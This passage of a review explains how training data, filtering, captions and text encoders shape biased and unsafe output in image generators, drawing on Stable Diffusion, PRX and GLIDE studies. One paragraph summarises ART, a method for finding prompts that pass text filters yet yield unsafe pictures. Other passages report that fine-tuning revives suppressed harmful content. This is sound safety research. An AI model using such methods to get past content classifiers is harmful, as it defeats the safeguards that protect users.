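The classifier labeled about 42% of the people as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or a mixed group. Men are 57% more common in images whose captions contain crime words than in the dataset overall. People who look Middle Eastern are about three times as common in those images as overall, and people who look Black are about one and a half times as common.

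To relate the data to the output, Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line. For a word $c$, let $x_c$ be the share of women in the data and $y_c$ the share in the generated pictures. The line predicts $\hat y_c = a + b\,x_c$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to make the squared errors as small as possible, and

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of $y_c$ over all words. The bottom line measures how much the words differ from one another in the output, and the top line measures how much of that difference the prediction misses. If $R^2$ is 1, every word lies exactly on the line. If it is 0, the share of women in the data is no help in predicting the output.

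The $R^2$ was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, so a straight line based on the training images accounts for almost two-thirds of the variation between words. That is a lot for a simple count that ignores everything else in the captions, but it still leaves large errors for individual words. Suppose the share of women in the output varies between words with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an invented figure). With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the errors around the line have a standard deviation of $30\times\sqrt{0.36}=18$ points. If the line predicts 40% women for a word, the actual share could easily be 25% or 55%.

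Several things could be behind the remaining third:

- Stable Diffusion trained on a later and larger LAION collection, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for its data.
- The classifiers make mistakes, and some words have few usable captions. The team required only 100 occurrences of a word in the dataset, and many of those images don't show an identifiable person.
- The model also learns from the captions of related words, such as "fisherman" for "sailor".
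- CLIP's text encoder has associations of its own from OpenAI's unpublished training data.
- The model might exaggerate the imbalances it finds.

The study can't show how much each of these contributes. It also can't show whether racial imbalances carry over in the same way, because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't White.

$R^2$ does not indicate whether a model exaggerates the imbalances in its data, because it measures only how closely the points follow a line, whatever the slope. A model that doubled every imbalance, so that 40% women in the data became 30% in the output and 60% became 70%, would have an $R^2$ of 1.

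### Does the model exaggerate its data?

Researchers call such exaggeration bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested for it directly, using 62 occupations. They took 500 LAION captions that mention each occupation and measured the percentage of women in the images, $T$. They then generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and measured the percentage of women again, $G$. Amplification is the increase in distance from an even split:

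$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

In their example, women appear in 25% of the training images for "engineer" but only 10% of the generated ones, so $A = 40-25 = 15$ percentage points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to amplify the gender imbalance in its data considerably.

Seshadri and colleagues argue that most of this comes from comparing prompts with captions that are worded differently. The prompts don't mention gender, but nearly 60% of the captions do, and they mention it more often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. About 68% of captions for female mechanics state the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women, leaving out the captions that state gender removes about 14 of the women and 24 of the men, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%.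 The remaining pictures are a better comparison for the prompt "mechanic", because their captions don't state gender either.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with captions that resembled the prompts more closely. In one version they left out captions that state gender. In another they used only the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. In a third they applied both restrictions.

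| Training captions used for the comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 (points) | Amplification, version 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompt and not stating gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

They also reversed the procedure and used the training captions as prompts. Amplification then fell to 0.68 points. This test is easier for the model, because many captions state the gender and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so the model wasn't just recalling memorised captions.

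So about two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the texts are similar. The remainder depends heavily on the prompt. With both corrections, it was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". For attorneys, women made up 9% of the portrait photos and 65% of the photos "at work". The remaining amplification could come from differences in wording that the two corrections don't capture, or from real exaggeration by the model. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the output, so their averages cover only occupations that leaned the same way in both.

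In this example, a user who asks for an engineer gets a woman one time in ten, whether or not researchers call that amplification. The finding matters more for the remedy, since captions seem to help set this default too. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type. Their figures for mechanics show how captions can make a default worse. When only the women's captions mention gender, the captions that just say "mechanic" mostly describe men.

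This is compatible with the regression on LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption that contained a word, however detailed the caption was, so the same mismatch between captions and prompts probably explains some of the variation that their regression does not. Neither study measured sexual content, so neither can show whether the same mechanism applies to words such as "Latina".

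### Why correlation isn't enough

The regression compares different words in the same model, so even a perfect correlation would not show what would happen if a developer changed a word's training images.

If a developer reweights the pictures of engineers until half of them show women, the regression line predicts that the model will draw more female engineers, but the change could be much smaller than predicted. If CLIP's text encoder puts "engineer" close to "man", the model could keep some of its tendency to draw men. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the encoder's influence from that of the images. The model would also still learn from pictures of technicians and mechanics, which the developer hadn't reweighted, and a reward model could shift the output back towards men afterwards.

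The encoder makes the correlation hard to interpret. If OpenAI's collection had the same imbalances as LAION, words associated more with men in LAION would also be associated more with men in the encoder. Both would push the output in the same direction, and the regression's estimate of the effect of LAION's images would include the encoder's effect.

To measure the effect of the training images alone, researchers have to train the same model more than once and change only the images. Friedrich and colleagues did this by varying the share of unsafe images.

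## Controlled training experiments

In *No Safe Dose* (May 2026), Friedrich and colleagues trained one image model on seven collections of captioned pictures that differed only in size and number of unsafe images. They knew of no earlier experiment that had isolated the share of unsafe training images this way.

### Seven training sets for one model

The model, PRX, is a flow-matching generator with 1.2 billion parameters and a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. Every run used the same settings and random seed, and lasted 100,000 training steps of 256 images each.

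The pictures came from three public collections of AI-generated images, most made with FLUX and the rest with Midjourney. LlavaGuard, an open model that checks pictures against a safety policy, flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million, or 1.2%. That is the rate for this one set of synthetic images, though the paper's appendix treats it as the natural rate for uncurated web data.

"Unsafe" here means flagged by LlavaGuard in any of nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty and disasters. More than a third of the flagged training images fall under weapons or drugs. The study excludes child sexual abuse material and other illegal content, which the researchers could not lawfully train on. They warn against treating the study's rates as evidence about such content.

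Each trained model generated 10,000 images from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, with 1,000 for each adversarial category. Many of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts, so some of the adversarial ones are real user requests. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers checked the images, and the table shows LlavaGuard's rates.

| Training set | Images | Unsafe images | Contamination rate | Unsafe output rate, all prompts | Adversarial prompts only | Safe prompts only |
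|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| Original | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| Raised to 5% | 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| Raised to 9.6% | 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| Random million | 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| Random 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
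| Concentrated million | 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

For the two raised sets the researchers had to add copies, because they had only 96,000 different unsafe pictures.

Among the four full-size sets, the unsafe output rate rises with the contamination rate, then levels off. It increases by 4 percentage points as contamination goes from 0% to 1.2%, but by less than one point between 5% and 9.6%.

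Each of these figures comes from a single trained model, and chance alone makes models differ. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained four more models on the original set and four more on the filtered set, and generated five batches of pictures from each. The models trained on the original set averaged between 21.6% and 22.0%. Those trained on the filtered set ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. Every filtered model did better than every unfiltered one, so there is little doubt that the unsafe images raise the rate. But a developer who trains only once could gain as little as 2 points from filtering or as much as 7. (In the published grid of results, the first row and the first column hold the same five numbers for both sets. This looks like a copying error, so the exact spread is uncertain. A later retraining with two seeds reproduced the rates at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% to within 0.4 points.)

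### Proportion, number or exposure

The original set and the concentrated million contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but these make up eight times as large a share of the concentrated million. Training on the concentrated million gives an unsafe output rate of 26.2%, compared with 20.6% for the original set, so the number of unsafe images can't be what determines the rate. The random million has the same share of unsafe images as the original set but only an eighth of the number, and its rate of 21.5% is not significantly different from 20.6%.

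Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the proportion matters, not the count. This seems to hold only above a certain dataset size, since the random set of 100,000 images gave a clearly higher rate, 23.5%, at the same proportion. They suspect that such a small set lacks diversity and makes the whole model worse.

Comparing the seven sets can't separate the effect of a high proportion of unsafe images from the effect of frequent exposure to them, because the two rise together. A run of 100,000 steps with 256 images each uses 25.6 million images in total, so the model goes through the full-size set about three times and through a set of one million about 26 times. Whatever the size of the set, the model trains on an unsafe image about 310,000 times if 1.2% of the set is unsafe, and nearly 2.5 million times if 9.6% is.

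To separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of how often the model trained on them, the researchers trained an extra model for 200,000 steps on a set with half of the unsafe images (0.6% of the data). By the end, it had trained on unsafe images about as often as the original model had after 100,000 steps. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, its unsafe output rate was 18.4% halfway through training and 18.8% at the end, so doubling the exposure made almost no difference. The original model's rate on the same prompts was 20.0%.

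This result supports the proportion as the explanation, though not conclusively. With 4,000 prompts, chance could easily produce the gap between 18.8% and 20.0%. The longer run also increased both exposure and training time, and more training lowers the rate in the early stages. The filtered model's rate fell from 33.5% after 25,000 steps to 15.6% after 100,000. If training beyond that point still lowers the rate slightly, it could have hidden a small increase from the added exposure. Training the filtered model for 200,000 steps would have settled this, but the researchers stopped at 100,000.

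Removing a given fraction of the unsafe images worked about as well in a dataset of 8 million images as in one of 1 million. The experiment didn't test datasets as large as LAION-5B, which has billions of images.

Friedrich and colleagues summarise the relationship with a Hill curve, a formula that pharmacologists use for the effect of a dose:

$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta q_{\max}\,\frac{p^n}{EC_{50}^n + p^n}$$

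Here $p$ is the contamination rate and $q$ the unsafe output rate. The fit gives an unsafe output rate of $q_0 = 16.6\%$ without contamination, a maximum increase of $\Delta q_{\max} = 10.6$ points, half of that increase at a contamination rate of $EC_{50} = 1.2\%$, and a steepness of $n = 1.16$. The curve levels off at about 27%. It fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.94, but this is weak evidence for its shape because the formula has four adjustable numbers and the seven sets have only four different contamination rates. The two smaller sets also raise the curve. At 1.2% contamination, it gives an unsafe output rate of 21.9%, more than the 20.6% the researchers measured for the full-size set.

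### How much filtering removes

In response to the 9,000 adversarial prompts, the model trained on the original set drew 2,053 unsafe pictures and the filtered model drew 1,644. Filtering therefore removed about a fifth of them:

$$\frac{22.8 - 18.3}{22.8} \approx 20\%$$

If the training set starts at 5% contamination, filtering reduces the share of pictures LlavaGuard flags from 28.2% to 18.3%, or by about a third. With the other three classifiers, applied to all 10,000 pictures, the reduction from the 1.2% level is between 16% and 23%. The rates themselves differ much more between classifiers. Two of the three flagged 9.2% of the filtered model's pictures, about half of LlavaGuard's figure.

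Friedrich and colleagues also describe the result as a "17-fold amplification", because 1.2% of the training images were unsafe and 20.6% of the generated ones were. This number is misleading because the 20.6% depends on the researchers' choice to make nine in ten prompts adversarial. With equal numbers of safe and adversarial prompts, about 12% of the same model's images would have been unsafe, a tenfold amplification. With only safe prompts, the share of unsafe images would have been lower than in the training data.

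More importantly, most of the 20.6% does not come from the 1.2%. After the researchers removed every flagged image, the rate was still 16.6%, and by the same reasoning the amplification would then be infinite. Removing the unsafe images lowered the rate by only 4 percentage points. That is still a large effect for such a small part of the data, since the output rate fell by more than 3 points for each point of contamination removed.

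### Nudity and hate

The overall rate combines kinds of content whose rates differ widely. The table shows the share of all 10,000 generated pictures that LlavaGuard assigned to each of six categories.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 unsafe training images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
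| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Filtering the original set cut nudity by 40% and sexual content by 25%, but violence by only 9%. Curation therefore reduces sexualised images considerably more than the overall reduction of a fifth suggests. Weapons and drugs were the largest group of unsafe training images, yet removing them lowered the output by less than a percentage point.

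Friedrich and colleagues find the strongest correlations with contamination for nudity and sexual content, and no significant correlation for hate or self-harm. Their explanation is that a model can draw a naked body only if it has learned what one looks like, but can assemble a humiliating scene from harmless parts, because whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. They recommend strict filtering for nudity and other measures for hate.

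The explanation is plausible, but the evidence about hate is weaker than it looks. Only about 3,000 of the training images were hateful, so removing them could hardly have changed much. In the set raised to 9.6%, the researchers added roughly 81,000 copies to each category, and hateful output more than doubled, from 57 pictures with the filtered model to 121. Nudity rose by slightly less in proportion, so hateful images may affect a model in much the same way as nude ones once there are enough of them. The self-harm figures are even weaker evidence, because the original set had only about 200 such images. To add 81,000 copies, the researchers must have repeated each one about 400 times.

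### Image quality after filtering

In an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering hardly changed a model's scores on everyday pictures, although developers have worried that it makes models worse at everything else. They generated 30,000 pictures with each model from the captions of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. The distance was 28.1 for the model trained on the filtered set and 27.9 for the one trained on the original. Scores for how well the pictures matched their captions and how much people would like them also hardly changed.

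Removing 1.2% of the images was unlikely to damage ordinary scenes. Prompts for dinner tables and dogs also can't show how much a filter harms results in the areas where it removes the most, such as medical illustration, breastfeeding or classical painting. The researchers also didn't check whether the filter changed the proportions of women and men, which a filter for sexual content easily does.

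Friedrich works for both the Technical University of Darmstadt and Black Forest Labs, which has a commercial interest in the subject and supplied part of the computing power. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) mentions steps to filter harmful and illegal content, and Black Forest Labs (2026) claims that its post-training measures reduce vulnerabilities by 77–98%. The paper's finding that filtering is cheap and useful but needs other safeguards fits this policy well. However, the team shares its models, generated images and labels on request with other researchers, who can use them to check the main results.

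### The floor at zero contamination

Friedrich and colleagues call the filtered model's 16.6% rate the floor, meaning the unsafe output that remains when the training set contains no flagged images. LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers also ran LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker on the 7.85 million images in the filtered set. Of these images, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the three classifiers.

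The researchers then filtered much more strictly, keeping only images that all four classifiers passed. This removed another 14.7% of the images, mostly because LlamaGuard flags far more than the others. A model trained on the remaining images still had an unsafe output rate of 13.6%. A small part of the improvement might come from training on fewer images, so they also compared two sets of 769,000 images. The unsafe output rate was 13.8% with the stricter filter and 15.3% with LlavaGuard alone.

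So missed images explain some of the floor but probably not most of it. Four classifiers can still miss the same images, particularly mildly suggestive ones, and a model could learn a good deal from many of these together.

The researchers also tested whether the floor came from the synthetic images. They took 1.5 million real web pictures from MONET, removed the 0.9% that LlavaGuard flagged, and trained the model again on the rest. The unsafe output rate rose to 23.1%, higher than with the unfiltered synthetic set.

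This is the most worrying number in the study for anyone who trains on web images, but it is hard to interpret because the captions, subjects and set size changed along with the source of the pictures. The researchers also didn't train a model on the same real pictures without the filter, so they can't say how much filtering helps on real data. They didn't repeat the four-classifier test on the real pictures either, although it would have removed only about 6% of them. The floor on real images might fall by more than the 3 points it fell on synthetic ones.

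If missed images aren't the main cause, the model must be putting unsafe pictures together from harmless parts. A model that has learned people, kitchen knives and red liquid from separate pictures can combine them when a prompt describes a stabbing. Thiel made the same point about abuse images. The combination doesn't always succeed. When the researchers used the filtered model to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did. The floor therefore comes mostly from prompts that sometimes produce unsafe pictures, and a user who keeps trying will often get one eventually.

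Measurement error may also account for part of the floor. After 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps, the rate was about 33%, and it was almost the same with 0%, 0.6% and 1.2% contamination. Models at that stage can't have been better at composing unsafe scenes than the finished ones. More likely, LlavaGuard reacts to badly formed bodies, and PRX is a small model whose finished pictures are far from perfect. Bad drawing can't be the whole explanation, because the finished models also draw imperfect people for safe prompts, and LlavaGuard flags only 1% of those pictures. But a distorted figure in a picture of a fight could well be enough for LlavaGuard to flag it.

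### A safer text encoder

In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to associations the text encoder had learned from its own training data. They tested this by retraining the model with two other encoders, CLIP and a safety-trained version of it called Safe-CLIP.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output rate, filtered images | Unsafe output rate, original images |
|---|---|---|
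| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In this experiment, filtering lowers the rate by 3 to 4 points with each encoder. Changing from CLIP to Safe-CLIP lowers it more, by 5 to 5.5 points. The two reductions add up, and filtered images with Safe-CLIP give less than half the rate of the original images with T5-Gemma.

A program that predicts human preferences scored pictures from both CLIP models clearly below those from T5-Gemma, but it scored Safe-CLIP no worse than ordinary CLIP. The lower scores therefore come mostly from using CLIP, rather than from using its safer version. Many current models use large language models as encoders, and their developers would have to find or train a safe version of the encoder they use. They would also have to choose it before training the image model, which learns to work with one encoder's output.

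In the later version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues no longer think the encoder is mainly responsible. They calculated the average difference between T5-Gemma's outputs for 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, and subtracted that component from the output for every prompt before generating images. If the encoder passed on unsafe meaning mainly through this component, the rate should have fallen. It went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a difference within the range of chance. The researchers now suspect that the cause is the image model's ability to combine what it has learned.

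The test rules out only the simplest way an encoder could carry unsafe meaning. If an encoder spreads that meaning over many components, or represents nudity and violence quite differently, subtracting one average would leave most of it in place. The encoder clearly has considerable influence, since Safe-CLIP lowers the floor by about a third compared with CLIP. But a model trained on filtered images with Safe-CLIP still generated unsafe images for nearly one prompt in ten.

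### Fine-tuning on safe images

Almost every developer trains a model further before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a collection of about 3,000 attractive real images with captions. None of the four classifiers flagged any of these images, but the unsafe output rate still rose in every model.

| Training set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase (points) |
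|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| Original | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| Raised to 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| Raised to 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| Random million | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
| Random 100,000 | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |
| Concentrated million | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |

Friedrich and colleagues point out that curation still has a benefit, though a smaller one, since the filtered model remains 6.9 points below the one with 9.6% contamination. But few developers would start with that much contamination. Compared with the model trained on the original set, the filtered model's advantage falls from 4 points to 1.3. It's uncertain whether the remaining 1.3 points are real, because only one model was fine-tuned per set and filtered models vary so much from run to run.

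The fine-tuning lasted 20,000 steps, so the model went through the same 3,000 pictures about 1,600 times. A shorter run of 1,000 steps raised the filtered model's rate by the same 8.7 points, so heavy repetition doesn't explain the increase. In the shorter run, the rate for the model with Safe-CLIP rose by a similar 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%, but stayed about 6 points below the other model's.

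The added unsafe output can't come from unsafe pictures in Alchemist, unless all four classifiers missed them. Friedrich and colleagues think fine-tuning makes the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so it draws what an adversarial prompt describes more convincingly. The result for real web images fits this explanation well, because a model trained on them from the start had a similar rate, 23.1%. On this explanation, a filtered model is partly safe because it draws certain things badly, and fine-tuning makes it better at drawing them as part of a general improvement. Fine-tuning doesn't remove a safeguard, because the filtered model was never trained to avoid anything.

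Fine-tuning also weakens other safety measures. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning could bring back harmful concepts that developers had suppressed after training, sometimes after very few steps or with very few images. The effect was stronger when the new images resembled the suppressed content. *SPQR* (2025) reports the same problem for several safety methods when users fine-tune on harmless, unrelated images. In these cases the unsafe knowledge was still in the weights, so its return is less surprising. The experiment with PRX suggests that leaving unsafe images out of the training data from the start doesn't prevent the problem either, at least for content that a model can put together from parts.

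A developer who relies on filtering should therefore measure the unsafe output rate after the last stage of training. Friedrich and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on captioned images, not methods that train a model towards human preferences.

### Safe prompts and ambiguous prompts

The unsafe output rate for the 1,000 safe prompts stayed between 0.5% and 1.5% across all training sets and didn't rise with contamination. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that ordinary users can't see contamination and that it matters only under adversarial prompts. This appears to contradict Schramowski and colleagues, who found that Stable Diffusion often generated nude images from "[country] body" prompts, which contain no request for nudity.

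The experiment used enough prompts to detect an effect as large as the one in Stable Diffusion. Across the three training sets with 5% or more contamination, 30 of 3,000 safe prompts (1.0%) produced an unsafe picture, compared with 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) for the filtered set. The experiment could still have missed an increase of half a percentage point, which would mean 5,000 more unsafe pictures a day on a service that produces a million.

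The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. Friedrich and colleagues divided theirs into safe and adversarial, and "Japanese body" fits neither group well. Such ambiguous prompts are easy to find with a deliberate search. *ART* (2024) describes a search of Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and their pictures, for 81 keywords connected with harm, with 1,000 prompts for each. The researchers kept the 15,607 prompts that three text classifiers passed but whose pictures were flagged by at least one of three image classifiers. They then trained two language models to write more such prompts, which succeeded in 56% to 63% of attempts against three open models. Because the researchers were looking for these prompts, the rates don't indicate how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe picture. The results show that a prompt can look harmless to a text filter and still produce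 one, but a random sample of safe prompts would include few like this.

The captions may matter more than the overall contamination rate. Applying Bayes' rule to caption words, as in the audits of LAION, gives the share of unsafe pictures among those captioned with a given word. In an invented example, "dancer" appears in 10,000 captions, and 50 of those pictures (0.5%) are unsafe. If a researcher makes eight copies of every unsafe picture, the share rises to about 4%, and most pictures of dancers are still harmless. In LAION, where the captions came from alt-text, the share for phrases such as "Japanese body" seems to have been far higher. A training set with a contamination rate of 3% can have several words with far higher unsafe shares than any ordinary word in a set with a rate of 9.6%.

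Friedrich and colleagues changed the overall rate but not the captions. Most of the captions were detailed machine-written descriptions, which are likely to mention nudity when a picture shows it, so a prompt that doesn't mention nudity would rarely draw on those pictures. Even the real web pictures in the study had new machine-written captions, so none of the models learned from alt-text.

The synthetic pictures are a less likely reason. They may well sexualise women under everyday words less often than web pictures do, but that would again be a difference in skew per word. Separate results on safe prompts for the model trained on real images would have helped to rule this out, but the researchers don't report them.

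The two studies can both be right. In PRX, unsafe training images affected the output for unsafe prompts. In Stable Diffusion, they also affected the output for harmless prompts, probably because so many of the images had ordinary words as captions. A direct test would train two models at the same contamination rate and change only the captions. The unsafe images would have explicit descriptions in the first model and a few harmless words in the second. If only the second model generated nudity for those words, the explanation would be correct, and the overall contamination rate, which developers usually report, would be a poor guide to what ordinary users will see.

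### The same images with different captions

The closest experiment so far concerns gender. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same million LAION pictures in the same order and changed only the captions. They replaced whole sets of captions rather than editing individual words for gender. One model learned from the original alt-text, another from long machine-written descriptions, and a third from machine-written descriptions of random length. Three of the researchers, including Friedrich, also worked on *No Safe Dose*, so most of the controlled evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

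Each run started from Stable Diffusion 1.1 instead of an untrained network to save computing time, and continued for four passes through the training pictures. The trained models then generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations, and FairFace counted the women and men in them.

Roughly 70% of the people in the training pictures for these occupations were men. The machine-written captions mentioned men about as often as the pictures showed them, and the models trained on those captions generated men at about the same rate, a clear increase over Stable Diffusion 1.1. The alt-text mentioned men much less often, and the model trained on it showed a smaller increase.

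Since the pictures were identical, the captions must have caused the difference between the models. This is firmer evidence than the comparisons by Seshadri and colleagues, who could only select captions after a model had been trained. But the pictures also matter. If a model simply followed the words, alt-text that rarely mentions men should have led to fewer men, but the number of men rose.

Accurate captions made the models' output follow the training pictures more closely. Because those pictures showed mostly men, the models generated more images of men. Developers who want a less skewed model therefore have to change the balance of the pictures, not only improve the captions.

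Even then, the outcome for a particular word is hard to predict. According to the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, men made up less than 30% of the psychologists in the training pictures and captions, but about 80% of those in the generated pictures. The researchers suggest that the training set had too few psychologists to change what the model already did. That would be a problem for reweighting in general, since rare words are also the most easily skewed. Starting from Stable Diffusion 1.1 may have made the mismatch worse, because that model already had defaults from LAION and its text encoder stayed the same.

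Caption length also affected how the models filled in details the prompt left open. After training on long descriptions, a model produced duller and more uniform pictures for short prompts, often with plain grey backgrounds. Brack and colleagues explain that such a model has learned to rely on the caption for every detail, so it fills in anything missing with the most generic option. Captions of random length largely avoided this problem and gave the best results overall. Long captions might even reduce sexualised defaults, if the generic picture of a dancer is clothed. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers had removed nude and sexual pictures from the training set beforehand.

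## Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered releases

The controlled experiments isolate the effect of filtering, but they use a small model and mostly synthetic pictures. Developers of public generators have filtered much larger collections of web images, and a few have reported how their models changed. Their reports are harder to interpret because a new release usually changes the architecture, text encoder or captions as well as the filter.

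### OpenAI's two GLIDE models

The cleanest comparison comes from OpenAI's 2022 account of how it prepared the hundreds of millions of captioned internet images used to train its generator DALL·E 2. To test its filters, the company trained GLIDE, an earlier generator, twice with the same settings, once on the unfiltered data and once on the filtered data.

The filters covered graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI built them in four steps:

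1. The team defined each category, collected a few hundred examples of images that did and didn't belong in it, and trained a first classifier.
2. To reduce false alarms, they set the classifier to flag nearly every unsafe image, at the price of flagging many harmless ones. People then labelled what it had flagged.
3. To find images that the classifier missed, they trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which unsafe images tended to slip through. They searched the unlabelled data for similar pictures, and people labelled those too.
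4. They ran the finished classifier on the whole dataset with a cautious threshold, preferring to lose harmless images rather than keep unsafe ones.

Filtering the training data for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI accepted the loss because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget what it has already learned.

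The filtered GLIDE model generally generated less explicit and graphic content when asked for it. OpenAI doesn't report rates, so we can't compare this reduction with the one-fifth reduction that Friedrich and colleagues measured on adversarial prompts.

### Fewer women after filtering

The two models also differed in a way OpenAI hadn't expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost exclusively men.

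OpenAI suspected two reasons why its filter removed more images of women than of men. The data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of them. The classifier may also have flagged images of women too readily. To measure the imbalance, the company counted keywords in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

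These figures confirm the direction of the effect but are too small to explain what happened to "a ceo". Suppose 25 of every 100 pictures of chief executives show women, and the filter removes 14% of the women and 6% of the men. That leaves 21.5 women and 70.5 men, so the share of women falls from 25% to about 23%, which is too small a change to notice in a model's output.

Something else must have contributed. The filter may have removed far more than 14% of the women in pictures relevant to this prompt, since the keyword count averages over all kinds of pictures. Guidance could also have turned a moderate majority of men into a near-total one. OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures it generated, and it may have picked "a ceo" as its example because the difference was so striking.

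### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI's remedy was reweighting. It illustrates the method with a dataset of equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training loss for every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the even split.

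With real data, nobody has a complete list of the groups that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore had a second classifier estimate the weights:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset.
2. Train a classifier to predict which of the two datasets an image came from.
3. For each image $x$ in the filtered set, divide the two probabilities that the classifier gives:

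$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

4. Multiply the image's training loss by $w(x)$.

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)/p_{\text{filtered}}(x)$ when equal numbers of images are drawn from both sets. It measures how much more common that kind of image was before filtering, so multiplying the filtered distribution by it gives back the unfiltered one. In the example, dogs fell from a half to a third, so their weight is 1.5, and cats rose from a half to two-thirds, so theirs is 0.75. A dog picture then counts twice as much as a cat picture, as in OpenAI's version.

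The second classifier must not learn the filter's exact rule. If it did, it would recognise every image the filter had kept, and they would all get the same weight, because each one is in both datasets. The balance would then stay as the filter had left it. OpenAI wanted a classifier that recognises broad groups, such as images of dogs, without predicting which individual images the filter would remove, so it used a very simple one, a linear model on top of the features from a small CLIP model.

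OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights. On the biased examples the company had found earlier, the output came much closer to the unfiltered model's. When OpenAI recounted the keywords, giving each caption its image's weight, the changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1% each, one a decrease and the other an increase. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear which was which, but the gap between them fell from 8 points to 2 either way. Most of the other keywords also moved back towards their old frequencies.

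Reweighting restores the balance of the unfiltered data, but that balance was already unfair. The unfiltered model drew more men than women for "a ceo", and OpenAI says that fixing biases in the original data was beyond the scope of this work.

Reweighting could also undo part of the filtering, because it gives the largest weights to the remaining images that most resemble the removed ones. If the filter has deleted many pictures of women in underwear, the classifier may well give high weights to pictures of women in swimwear. The word "woman" would return to its old frequency, but the more suggestive pictures would count for more. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility and reports no measurement of explicit output after reweighting, so it is unknown whether the problem occurred.

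### Removing duplicates

Large weights may also make a model more likely to reproduce training images, because a weight of 4 works much like four copies of the image. OpenAI found that earlier models reproduced training images because of copies in the dataset. The company generated pictures for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred that matched the original image. All of these originals had many near-duplicates in the dataset.

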